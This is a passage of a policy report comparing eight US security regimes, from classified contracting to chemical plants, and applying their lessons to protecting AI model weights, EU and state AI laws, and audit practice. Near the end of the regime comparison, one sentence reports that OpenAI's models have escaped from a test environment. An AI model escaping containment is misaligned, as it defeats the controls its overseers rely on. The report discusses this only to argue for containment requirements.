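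### Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements

A prescriptive requirement specifies the safeguard a company must use. An outcome-based requirement specifies the result and lets the company choose the safeguard. A risk-informed requirement varies with the threats a company faces or the harm a failure could cause.

| Type | A possible rule for model weights | What the company has to show |
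|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Staff sign in with hardware keys | That every account needs a key |
| Outcome-based | A stolen password alone gives nobody access to weights | That its chosen method achieves this |
| Risk-informed | Sign-on is stricter for more dangerous models | That its risk assessment is sound and its safeguards match it |

Prescriptive rules are the easiest to follow and check. One security manager told RAND that the rules for classified contracts were easier to comply with because they left little ambiguity. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid. Companies may also assume that meeting every listed requirement makes them secure.

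RAND gives the example of a university that keeps high-risk chemicals in one building. A rule requiring a fence would make the university enclose much of an open campus, even though controlling entry to the building would work better. An outcome-based rule to secure the chemicals would let the university control entry instead.

The flexible types create more work for the company and for whoever checks it. A company under an outcome-based rule usually has to assess its weaknesses and write a plan explaining how its safeguards meet the objective. Under a risk-informed rule, it must also keep its threat assessment up to date. A regulator or outside assessor then has to judge whether the plan is good enough, and two reviewers may disagree. Without that review, a company could choose the cheapest safeguards and call them sufficient.

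Many regimes mix the types. For example, the former rules for chemical plants applied only to sites with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, which is a risk-informed test. The requirements for those sites were outcome-based.

### Classified contracts

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) covers US contractors that handle classified information. It is the closest of the eight regimes to the division described in earlier sections because it uses NIST's risk management process.

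eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* (as of July 2026) requires every contractor to appoint certain officials. A senior management official is accountable for the facility's operations and may not delegate that accountability to a subordinate manager. Other officials run physical and personnel security, the insider-threat programme and, if the contractor processes classified information on its own computers, the security of those systems. One employee may hold several of these posts.

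A family of companies may share one insider-threat programme under one official, but each cleared company in the family must appoint that official separately. This means no company can later claim that it thought another was responsible.

Common controls need their own approval. *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, a page from DCSA, the defence agency that oversees these contractors, explains the procedure. The contractor writes a plan for the common controls and states whether each one provides the required protection fully or only as part of a hybrid control. It also signs a list of the facilities that may inherit them. No system may inherit the controls until a government official approves the plan, and the contractor needs a new approval whenever it adds or changes a common control. A regional official can approve a plan for one region, but a plan that covers all regions goes to headquarters.

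For an individual system, the contractor starts from a default rating of moderate for confidentiality and low for integrity and availability, unless the contract sets another, according to the eCFR. NIST's own baselines apply the highest of the three ratings to all three. Keeping the ratings separate suits a system whose main danger is a leak, because the contractor does not also have to pay for strong protection against downtime. A leak is often the main danger for a store of model weights too.

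The contractor then tailors the baseline, and overlays can make this step much shorter. With only DCSA's general overlay, nine controls are officially not applicable. Adding the overlay for shared computers with no network connection raises that number to 120. The contractor must explain in writing why it drops any other control. The government must authorise each system before the contractor can use it for classified work.

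A contractor that cannot follow the rule may ask for a waiver. It must explain why compliance is impractical or unreasonable, identify alternative measures and propose how long the waiver should last. The waiver takes effect only once the government approves it. By contrast, NIST's general conditions for compensating controls let an organisation approve its own substitutes and do not require an end date.

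DCSA also distinguishes two kinds of two-person rule. Dual authorisation means that two people must approve an action. Two-person integrity means that both are physically present throughout, which DCSA requires when staff transfer data from a more highly classified system to a less classified one. An AI developer should specify which kind its rule on exporting weights requires, because someone who approves an export remotely cannot see whether a colleague plugs in a second disk.

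Commercial AI companies may soon find it easier to enter this system. In an October 2026 memo, the Pentagon ordered a study of common or reciprocal security approvals, which could let several military departments rely on one authorisation of an AI service (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*). The study will also examine the physical facilities and network access that vendors need.

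### Defence suppliers

Many defence suppliers never see classified information but receive sensitive documents such as engineering drawings. The government calls such material controlled unclassified information (CUI). A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires suppliers to protect it using the controls in NIST's SP 800-171. Suppliers must still follow Revision 2, although NIST has published Revision 3.

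The same list applies to a small workshop and a large aircraft manufacturer. A company can run shared services for its systems, but compliance depends on each system that handles the information. To win a contract covered by a rule published in the Federal Register (2024), a supplier must have a passing assessment for all the information systems involved and affirm that it continues to comply.

Defense Department suppliers can request an exception to a security requirement by explaining in writing either why it does not apply or how an "equally effective" alternative gives equivalent protection, according to the provision quoted in Summit 7's *Requesting Exceptions from DoD CIO*. The department's chief information officer considers the request. Having one office judge all requests should make decisions more consistent than leaving them to each contracting officer.

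A supplier can use an outside cloud service only if the service offers protection equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate baseline. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the US government accused ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace of storing defence information in a cloud without ensuring that it met this standard, and of lacking system security plans for long periods. The government did not identify any cyberattack or data breach. An AI developer with defence contracts would face the same problem if it rented servers and relied on the cloud company's reputation to meet the standard.

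The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to add stronger checks to these duties. Its second phase would have required many suppliers to be assessed by outside companies from November 10, 2026, but the department suspended that phase in July. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60 Day Review* (2026) notes that self-assessments and the underlying contract clause stayed in force. On September 3, the department told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from existing contracts and open tenders, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the government can still evaluate suppliers itself during the pause.

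Cost was the main complaint. The department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two figures are comparable, self-assessment saves only about a third, because the supplier still has to prepare its systems and documents.

Defining more clearly what needs protection might save more. At a November hearing covered in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, suppliers said that unclear marking leads them to secure whole packages of data when only a small part is sensitive. The head of a five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. He said a Pentagon task force had also concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing such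 costs.

Marking would not solve everything. Another witness said that a supplier often cannot remove the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing without losing details its subcontractor needs. The list of requirements was also written mainly to protect documents, so it did not fit every kind of system in the industry. The department's chief information officer said that CMMC had not addressed how to make a manufacturing line resilient to cyberattacks.

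The task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The second phase was still on hold as of the November hearing.

Suppliers that handle information tied to critical programmes or especially valuable assets may face further requirements from SP 800-172, which is meant to protect against attackers with the resources of a state. NIST finalised Revision 3 on May 13, 2026. According to Mondaq, it adds 80 controls, withdraws 12 and significantly changes 12, and much of the new material covers suppliers and purchasing. As in SP 800-53, some controls contain blanks to fill in.

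CMMC does not yet apply the new revision, and its highest level still uses 24 requirements from the February 2021 version. But agencies may put the new controls into individual contracts, so a supplier could have one contract based on the old version and another based on the new one. The supplier would then have to decide whether to run two sets of controls or apply the stricter set everywhere.

### Federal cloud services

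FedRAMP lets federal agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. The provider rates the service as low, moderate or high impact and starts from the matching baseline, which FedRAMP derives from SP 800-53. The provider implements some controls across its whole company and others only for that service. The customer has to configure or provide the rest.

In FedRAMP's security plan template, the provider records every control's origin as corporate, system-specific, a mixture of the two, shared with the customer, or inherited from another authorised service. The fictional developer in the previous section needed almost exactly this information when it moved its inference service to a cloud company. A developer could copy this part of the template without joining FedRAMP.

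A provider that cannot implement a control as written may describe an alternative implementation. The agency that uses the service then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Another agency can rely on the same evidence but has to make its own decision.

The programme has had trouble keeping up with the number of services. Mitch and colleagues report that delays led some agencies to use services that FedRAMP had not authorised. In March 2025, the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced a reform called FedRAMP 20x, which is meant to replace much of the written description with automated evidence that a service achieves certain security results. This moves the programme towards outcome-based requirements, but only for results that software can measure. Software can check whether storage is encrypted, for example, but not whether the right executive approved an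 exception.

### Health care and payment cards

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects electronic patient records. It applies to more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations, from hospital chains to doctors who work alone. Each must appoint a security official and analyse its own risks. A clinic can hire another company to store its records, but only under a contract that requires the company to protect them.

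The HIPAA Security Rule divides its instructions into "required" and "addressable" items. An organisation must carry out every required item, and every addressable item that it assesses as reasonable and appropriate for its circumstances. If it decides an addressable item is not, it must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. Encrypting stored records is addressable, so a clinic with unusual equipment could protect them in another way.

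Some organisations treated "addressable" as "optional". In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to end the distinction and make all the items mandatory, with a few specific exceptions. This would close the loophole, but clinics with good reasons to use the flexibility would lose it.

For the smallest clinics, the loss may be smaller than it seems. Mitch and colleagues note that many small providers had difficulty completing the required risk assessments because they lacked expertise. A doctor without security staff cannot easily judge whether an alternative is equivalent to encryption, and may find a plain instruction easier to follow. Larger hospitals can make that judgement and would have more reason to object.

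The payment card industry starts with stricter rules. Its own council sets 12 main requirements, grouped under six goals. Merchants and payment processors handle much the same data, so the council can describe the controls in detail. The requirements cover the systems that handle card data and those connected to them. A shop can reduce its work by separating its payment terminals from the rest of its network or by using an outside payment company. It may depart from a requirement only if it meets the tests for substitutes and customised controls described earlier.

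### Electricity, nuclear plants and chemicals

Electricity companies depend on one another because a failure at one can spread through the grid. A blackout in 1965 left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without power and led to the creation of the industry body NERC. Its standards were voluntary for decades, and some companies didn't fully follow them. After a larger blackout in 2003, Congress made compliance mandatory through the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC still writes the standards, and a federal commission approves and enforces them.

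NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards require company-wide security policies and a senior manager responsible for them. Most technical requirements depend on each computer system's impact rating, which the company sets at high, medium or low according to how badly the system's loss or misuse could affect the grid. The computers in a large control centre may be high impact, while those at a small substation are low.

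Some requirements apply only where they are technically feasible. For example, an old device in a control centre may be unable to limit failed sign-in attempts or raise an alert about them. The company can then apply for a technical feasibility exception. Its application must describe the measures it will use instead and when it expects the exception to end. These exceptions are available only for requirements that mention technical feasibility.

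Rating each system separately directs effort to the most important ones, but it could underestimate the risk of an attack on many small substations at once. Industry leadership may also have made the standards less demanding. A 2019 government review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that the standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation.

Nuclear operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's security rules contain many specific physical requirements and define the attackers a plant must be able to resist. Each site has its own security plan. An operator can use the same policies at several plants, but the position of barriers and guards depends on the site.

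A nuclear plant operator may use an alternative measure in place of a specific security requirement if the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it first. The operator has to show that the measure meets the same overall objectives and protects the plant as well as the original requirement would. In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to revise its reactor security rules within 18 months to reduce unnecessary burdens, so the conditions for alternatives could change.

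The chemical industry had the most flexible rules. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a high-risk site had to meet 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and protecting computer systems. Its owner proposed the safeguards in a site security plan. The government could reject a plan for failing to meet a standard, but not for lacking a particular measure. Owners therefore had little need for a separate exceptions procedure.

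Despite this flexibility, the programme became outdated. A review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade, and that some sites no longer considered it relevant. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, and the government still could not enforce the standards when RAND published its report in 2025, although more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of the sites.

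### The eight regimes side by side

Several of these rules were changing in 2025 and 2026, so the last column gives a date for each.

| Regime | Set for the organisation | Shared | Set per system or site | How a firm may depart | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classified contracts (NISP)** | Named security officials, annual self-inspection | Approved common controls, insider-threat programme | Baseline and government authorisation | Time-limited waiver with alternative measures | In force, July 2026 |
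| **Defence suppliers (DFARS and CMMC)** | One list of requirements for all suppliers, affirmation of compliance | Company services, outside cloud equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate | Security plan and assessment | Written case to the department's chief information officer | Contract clause in force, outside assessments paused, November 2026 |
| **Federal cloud (FedRAMP)** | The provider's corporate controls | Controls inherited from other services or shared with customers | Impact level and baseline | Alternative implementation that the agency accepts | Reform announced in March 2025 |
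| **Health care (HIPAA)** | Security official, risk analysis | Work by contractors under a security agreement | Safeguards based on the risk analysis | Documented alternative to an addressable item | Proposal to end the distinction, January 2025 |
| **Payment cards (PCI DSS)** | Security policies and responsibilities | Services from payment companies | Controls on systems that handle card data | Compensating control or customised approach | Version 4.0.1, June 2024 |
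| **Electricity (NERC CIP)** | Policies and a responsible senior manager | Company-wide training and staff checks | High, medium or low impact rating | Technical feasibility exception, where the requirement allows it | Mandatory, 2025 |
| **Nuclear plants** | Licence and company policies | Procedures used at several plants | Site security plan | Alternative measure with prior approval | Revision ordered in May 2025 |
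| **Chemicals (CFATS)** | Company policies, if the owner chose them | Services for several sites, if the owner chose them | Risk tier and plan to meet 18 standards | Free choice of safeguards, subject to approval of the plan | Authority expired in 2023, not enforceable in 2025 |

### Why the regimes differ

The regimes differ partly because different people bear the harm. If a chemical plant or reactor fails, most of the victims may be neighbours who have no say in how much the owner spends on security. Mitch and colleagues argue that governments regulate these industries because owners bear only part of the losses. In classified contracting, the government is protecting its own secrets and can refuse to share them with a company that doesn't comply.

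One careless merchant can increase fraud across a payment card network, and one careless electric utility can destabilise its neighbours. The stronger companies in both industries therefore had a reason to set common rules without waiting for the government. The card industry still enforces its own rules, but the electricity industry eventually needed legal backing for them.

How detailed the rules can be also depends on how similar the companies are. Card merchants handle the same kind of data, so detailed rules fit most of them. Chemical sites range from large factories to university buildings, so a detailed rule that suits one may make no sense for another.

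The number of companies limits how much flexibility a regulator can supervise. The NRC can read a security plan for each nuclear site, but the health department cannot do the same for more than a million organisations. Those organisations are also too varied for uniform rules, and both problems help explain why the department's addressable items were open to abuse. The Defense Department faced much the same difficulty with its suppliers. It chose one list of requirements for all of them and planned to use outside assessors, and the smallest companies then complained most about the cost.

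These explanations are incomplete. A regime's form may depend as much on recent accidents and votes in Congress as on the features of its industry. The electricity standards became mandatory after a blackout, and Congress let the chemical rules lapse even though the danger to neighbours remained.

### Features that suit a few large AI developers

There are few leading AI developers. Some build data centres while others rent them, and they use several kinds of AI chip. Most of the people who would suffer worst from the theft of a dangerous model are outside the company that developed it. In these respects, AI development most resembles the nuclear industry, where a regulator can examine each site and the public bears much of the risk.

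Outcome-based requirements with individually reviewed plans would therefore suit these developers better than one long list of safeguards. The rule could specify which attackers a developer must stop, as the NRC's rules do, and define them using RAND's five classes of attacker. A developer would need approval before departing from a specific measure. Review after the fact is less suitable because a developer cannot recall stolen weights.

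Electricity's system of impact ratings would also be useful to AI developers, because many of their systems never touch model weights and do not all need the strictest controls. The ratings would have to change so that any system with a full copy of a dangerous model receives the highest one, however minor the system's role. A thief gains as much from a forgotten copy on a research machine as from the main store, whereas a small substation can do less damage to the grid than a large control centre.

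Classified contracting offers the best procedure to copy for common controls. The provider would list the systems that may inherit a control, state which part of the control it covers, and get a new approval before changing the control. The rule about appointments would help companies with several subsidiaries. If one subsidiary trains models and another sells access to them, both could use the same insider-threat team, but each would have to appoint the team's head in writing.

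FedRAMP's reusable assessments would save work where several developers rent from the same cloud provider. One assessor could examine the provider's buildings and staff checks, and each developer would then assess only its own part. Developers would still have to consider how their use differs, since a data centre that is secure enough for office software may not be secure enough for model weights.

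A few prescriptive rules would still be worthwhile. Developers with different chips may need different encryption methods, but they can all keep weights off laptops and maintain a register of copies. RAND's experts largely agreed on the basic measures at SL1 and SL2, so a regulator could prescribe many of those and set required outcomes for the higher levels. The basic rules would also give smaller developers something definite to follow.

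The main argument against outcome-based rules is that a developer could persuade an inexperienced reviewer to accept a weak plan. Much of the expertise in AI infrastructure is inside the companies, and a regulator that oversees only a few of them may come to depend on their explanations. Purely prescriptive rules would avoid some of that dependence, but they would need constant revision, and a developer with unusual hardware would soon need many exceptions. Requiring measurable tests is better, because a reviewer who does not understand every detail of a limit on outbound data can still see how long a dummy file takes to leave.

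There is also a case for some industry leadership. If several developers have equally capable models, a thief can target the one with the weakest protection, so one company's security spending protects the public less unless its competitors spend too. The electricity industry had a similar problem with weak links, and its early experience suggests that AI developers could write common standards quickly but some would not follow them without a penalty.

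### Where the comparison fails

None of the eight regimes deals with a loss quite like the theft of model weights. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and issue another. A blackout is obvious, and investigators can trace its cause. But an AI developer may never learn that somebody has copied its weights, and the thief can use them for years. Regulators in other industries have improved their rules after visible failures, but AI regulators could not count on such lessons. Mitch and colleagues also note that there is little precedent showing how a security lapse at an AI company could cause serious harm to society.

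The comparison with nuclear plants is weaker when the attacker is a state. US rules do not require a nuclear operator to protect against attacks by a foreign enemy, because defending the country is the government's job. To meet SL5, however, a company must withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A regime that closely followed the nuclear approach would leave part of that defence to the government and would have to specify which part, for example vetting staff or sharing intelligence about planned operations.

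Classified contracting does assume that foreign spies are a threat, but the government owns the secrets and decides what they are. An AI developer creates its own secrets, so it would have to decide which algorithmic insights need protection. The defence suppliers' complaints show that vague marking can be expensive even when a government department is responsible for it. A developer marking its own research would also be tempted to mark too little, because strict handling slows its staff.

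AI developers may also replace their chips and training methods within a few years, whereas a nuclear site can keep much the same layout for decades, which gives a regulator time to study it. If every change needed the same approval as changes to a classified system, a developer might have to choose between delaying an important security update and breaking the rules. Reviewers could approve certain kinds of change in advance, such as replacing a server with an identical one, and focus on new connections and locations. Urgent security repairs would need a similar exemption, with a review afterwards.

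Rules that depend on government contracts would also miss some AI developers. Companies accept the requirements of classified contracting and FedRAMP because they want federal business, and those that don't want it can opt out. A developer with enough private customers could also opt out, even if its model weights were as dangerous as a contractor's.

Older regimes were designed to protect passive things, such as chemicals and patient records. OpenAI's models, however, have escaped from a test environment. A regulator that copied an existing rulebook would have to add requirements for containing the model, and could not rely on other industries' experience to write them.

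## Legal duties of AI developers and the checking of controls

Lawmakers have begun to give AI developers security duties, but mostly let the companies choose their controls. The European Union requires adequate protection for the most capable models, while state laws in the US mainly require developers to publish their security practices. In either case, someone has to check that the controls exist and work, and other industries have often done this badly.

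### The cybersecurity duty in the EU AI Act

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider must also document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold it is reviewing.

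The article requires an outcome but doesn't prescribe controls or specify which should be common and which system-specific. It also doesn't specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop, so "adequate" could mean protection against criminals or against intelligence agencies.

The duty falls on the company that provides the model, even if another company owns the machines. A developer that rents its data centre must therefore secure the building through its contract with the operator. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the duty applies whether the provider supplies the model on its own or as part of a product.

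### Substitutes under the EU Code of Practice

Providers may rely on the EU's Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written to support the law. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is then presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Signing the Code is optional, but a provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

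The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to ASIS International, the chapter's requirements cover cyber and physical security, insider risks and the management of security risk across the company. Developers must protect a model from unauthorised release, access and theft throughout its life. The chapter therefore covers all the kinds of control described earlier, from company-wide governance to the protection of individual machines.

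Signatories first set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. They then adopt the measures listed in the Code, or replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A company may do this because its organisation or infrastructure differs from the kind the Code was written for. It doesn't have to prove that the original measure is impossible, so the rule is closer to the payment card industry's customised approach than to its compensating controls.

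A developer whose storage software moves files between thousands of disks may find it impractical to list every device that stores its unreleased weights. It could instead keep all copies inside one enclosed system that blocks saving them anywhere else. This would be a good substitute if the objective is to know where every copy is, and the developer could test it by trying to save a copy outside the system. A promise by staff not to make extra copies would fail this test because it would not block the attempt.

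### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework. The law requires governance and disclosure but lets the developer choose the technical controls.

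A developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Using a stolen model to build a competing product would not meet that part of the definition. The state might therefore not learn of a theft until somebody has been hurt, when it is too late to warn other developers about the method.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also centres on a published framework. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company does not break the law merely by breaking its promises under the accord.

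Laws of this kind hold a company to what it has written down, which can discourage it from making definite commitments. A developer that promises to test its limit on outbound data every month is in breach if it misses one test, while hardly anything would put it in breach of a promise of "appropriate" monitoring. An audit against a company's own framework can't be stricter than the framework, so the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised would also weaken the audit. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring each framework to name the attackers the company intends to stop and the tests it will run, while leaving the choice of controls to the company.

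### Reusing evidence about shared controls

An auditor who knows how a developer divides its controls can avoid repeating work. Assessors can reuse one set of findings on a common control for every system that inherits it, but they need to assess the central part of a hybrid control and each system's part separately.

The fictional developer with three systems would need 24 full assessments instead of 36, plus a short check for each of its 18 dependencies on shared services, to confirm that the findings apply to the system in question. If a short check takes a fifth as long as a full assessment, the total is:

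24 + (18 × 0.2) = 27.6 full assessments

The developer still saves almost a quarter of the work. Reuse would save nothing if each short check took two thirds as long as a full assessment, since 18 × ⅔ = 12. That could happen if the provider's report is so vague that every assessor has to investigate the service again.

The short check should cover the report's date, its scope and the values entered in the control's blanks. Suppose an assessor tested the key service in January, when only the inference servers used it, and the evaluation team connects its machines in June. The January report is still evidence that the service stores keys safely, but it doesn't show that the list of approved machines is correct for the evaluation environment.

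Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors should obtain existing reports by independent assessors and confirm that these cover the training environment, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. The yearly independent audits should cover material changes, such as a new model architecture. Auditors should also check whether the company fixed earlier problems and whether independent auditors verified the fixes.

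The check on scope matters because a developer can have a favorable report that covers the wrong systems. Mitch and colleagues note that US agencies can use models such as Anthropic's Claude through government-approved cloud services. This lets developers serve government clients without applying the full set of security controls to their internal development environments. The approval may be good evidence of the cloud service's security, but a thief could take the same weights from the cluster that trained them.

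Auditors often test only a sample. For secure model development, the Cloud Security Alliance has them obtain a complete inventory of models and compare it with training logs and deployment pipelines before choosing the sample. This comparison may reveal a model missing from the inventory.

Sampling works less well for copies of weights. Suppose a developer has 20 copies and one is badly protected. An assessor who examines five at random will miss it three times out of four. In many other audits, a fault in one item out of 20 would be tolerable, but a thief needs only one copy. Assessors should therefore use software to run simple checks on every copy, such as checking who can read it, and sample only for work that takes human judgement.

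### Gaps between two successful audits

Two companies can both pass their audits while neither carries out a control they both rely on. Suppose a chip supplier's engineers sometimes connect remotely to a data centre that an AI developer rents from a cloud company, in order to diagnose faults. The cloud company's auditor leaves these connections out because the developer asked for the support, and the developer's auditor leaves them out because they end at machines the cloud company runs. Both reasons are reasonable, but nobody has tested whether an engineer could reach the model weights.

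The auditors could avoid this by starting from the requirement. If only authorised people may reach servers that hold weights, the auditors would list every way to reach those servers and ask who controls each one. The two companies should then sign the same division of duties, because separate lists can contradict each other without anyone noticing. A joint test would provide even better evidence. The supplier's engineer could try to connect without approval. The cloud company would then show that it blocked the attempt, and the developer would show that it received the alert.

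Joint tests cost more than reading two existing reports, and the companies may not want to show each other their records. A developer can limit the expense by running joint tests only where a mistake would expose model weights. For the air conditioning or the company calendar, the separate reports are probably enough.

### Health-care audits that skipped technical safeguards

The legal power to audit companies is of limited use if the regulator has few staff or examines the wrong controls. The US Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the health privacy law HIPAA, last carried out its periodic audits in 2016 and 2017, when it examined 166 health-care organisations and 41 of their contractors, according to Foley & Lardner's *OCR Says HIPAA Audits Will Resume*. The law covers more than a million organisations, so the office audited about one in 5,000.

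The audits were also narrow. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) found that they assessed only 8 of the 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules. Two of the eight concerned administrative security safeguards, and none concerned physical or technical safeguards such as locks, encryption or access controls.

The HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed the Office for Civil Rights' procedures and 30 of its 207 audit reports, all about hospitals and health systems. It concluded that the Office for Civil Rights had met its legal duty to carry out audits, but that its oversight had not been effective at improving cybersecurity. Reported breaches affecting at least 500 people rose by 87 per cent between 2016 and 2022. This increase is weak evidence against the audits, because attackers may have become more active over the same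 years. The audits' narrow scope is stronger evidence against them, because an audit can't find technical weaknesses in areas it doesn't examine.

Lack of money explains part of the problem. Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024) reports that investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose by 306 per cent, which works out to roughly 5.8 times as many complaints per investigator (4.06 ÷ 0.70). The office had fewer than 100 investigators in August 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that its budget held steady at about $38 million from 2018 to 2020 and traces the staffing figure to a letter from the office's director. She was explaining why the office needed more money, so she had a reason to stress the shortage.

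An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to visit, so a backlog on that scale is unlikely. It could more easily repeat the other mistake, because policies and training records are simpler to review than a chip's protected memory. A regulator with lawyers but few engineers would be tempted to check mostly governance controls.

Relying on companies to check themselves has worked poorly too. The Defense Department at first let its suppliers declare that they met its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of suppliers and found that they had not implemented the controls consistently. The deficiencies Mitch and colleagues list include missing multifactor authentication, poor handling of known software flaws and weak protection of sensitive information. Multifactor authentication is an SL1 measure, so an AI developer's unsupported claim to have reached SL3 should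 be treated as weak evidence.

### Payment-card scanners that missed known flaws

Outside assessors can also fail, even when they test real systems. Online shops that accept payment cards must regularly pass an automated remote security scan. Only larger merchants face an audit on their premises, so the scan is the main outside check for most shops. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners on an online shop they built with 35 deliberate flaws. Six of the flaws concerned how the shop stored card numbers and passwords, which a remote scan cannot detect. Scanners could detect the other 29, and the industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those before certification.

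The researchers bought or tried six commercial scanning services, four of which the industry's council had approved. They first had each service scan the shop with every flaw in place. Then they repaired only what that service told them to repair and asked for another scan. This showed which flaws each scanner could find and which could remain in a shop it certified.

| Scanning service | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
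|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified the shop while serious flaws remained. None noticed, for example, that it sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but four certified the shop without insisting on a repair, although the industry's guidelines treat this flaw as an automatic failure.

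Price was a poor guide to quality. The most thorough service was not the most expensive, and Scanner 4, which ran on Scanner 1's technology, produced the same results for about a sixth of the price.

Rahaman and colleagues then examined 1,203 real shopping sites with a tool that ran 17 of the tests without disturbing the sites. It found at least one flaw on 94 per cent of them, and 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The researchers could not confirm that each site held a certificate, but they assumed that most did because banks require one. Some sites may have been operating without a valid scan, which would be a failure by the banks rather than by the scanners.

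Six services are a small sample of an industry that had 97 approved vendors at the time, and the results date from 2019, so they do not show how good today's scanners are or whether approved services are generally better than unapproved ones. But the researchers had planted every flaw themselves, so they knew exactly what each scanner had missed. Ordinary audits cannot measure this, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

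An AI developer could test its own assessors in the same way. Before an audit, a few trusted staff could place a dummy weights file on an unlisted research machine, leave a former employee's account active and loosen one outbound limit on a system without real weights. If the assessor finds only one of the three flaws, the rest of the report deserves less trust. The staff would need to keep a sealed list of the flaws and fix them all after the audit, because attackers could exploit any that remained. A regulator could run the same test before accrediting an assessor.

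The developer or regulator should decide before the assessment which findings mean automatic failure. An assessor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to call an open connection to the model weight store a minor issue. If the list of failing findings is fixed in writing, the assessor would have to break a rule to pass the company despite one of them.

### RAND's four governance models

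In research for RAND, Mitch and colleagues outline four models for who might set and enforce security requirements for AI developers. They rate each model on the security it would achieve, how likely developers are to comply, and how well it limits the burden on developers.

| Model | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
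| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These are the researchers' judgements, and small differences should not carry much weight. The study's summary gives industry-led certification the best rating for limiting the burden, but a later comparison lists the burden as "moderate", the same as for federal authorisation.

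Standards enforced by government would need a new law from Congress. An institute in the Department of Commerce would sort models into tiers by the computing power used to train them. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against attacks by nation states, submit a security plan and undergo regular audits and penetration tests by government specialists. Developers of models between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations would have to meet a prescribed baseline and have a yearly audit. Developers of models below 10²³ operations would register their models and certify their own compliance. All developers covered by the law would report significant incidents, including unauthorised access and theft, within 72 hours.

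This model would reach every high-risk developer, including those with no interest in government contracts. It is also the only model that could compel a reluctant company to pay for protection that mainly benefits the public. However, its costs could slow research and favour large companies, and the government may lack the expertise to keep the rules current.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. A small model trained on a larger model's answers may need little computing power and still have some of the larger model's dangerous abilities. RAND's thresholds would also differ from the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk but only in RAND's middle tier.

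The proposed fines start at $100,000 for moderate violations, such as late incident reports, and at $10 million for critical failures, plus daily penalties of, for example, $5 million. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2 per cent. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion would reach that cap of $400 million after 78 days of daily penalties. After that, the regulator would have to rely on its power to suspend training or deployment.

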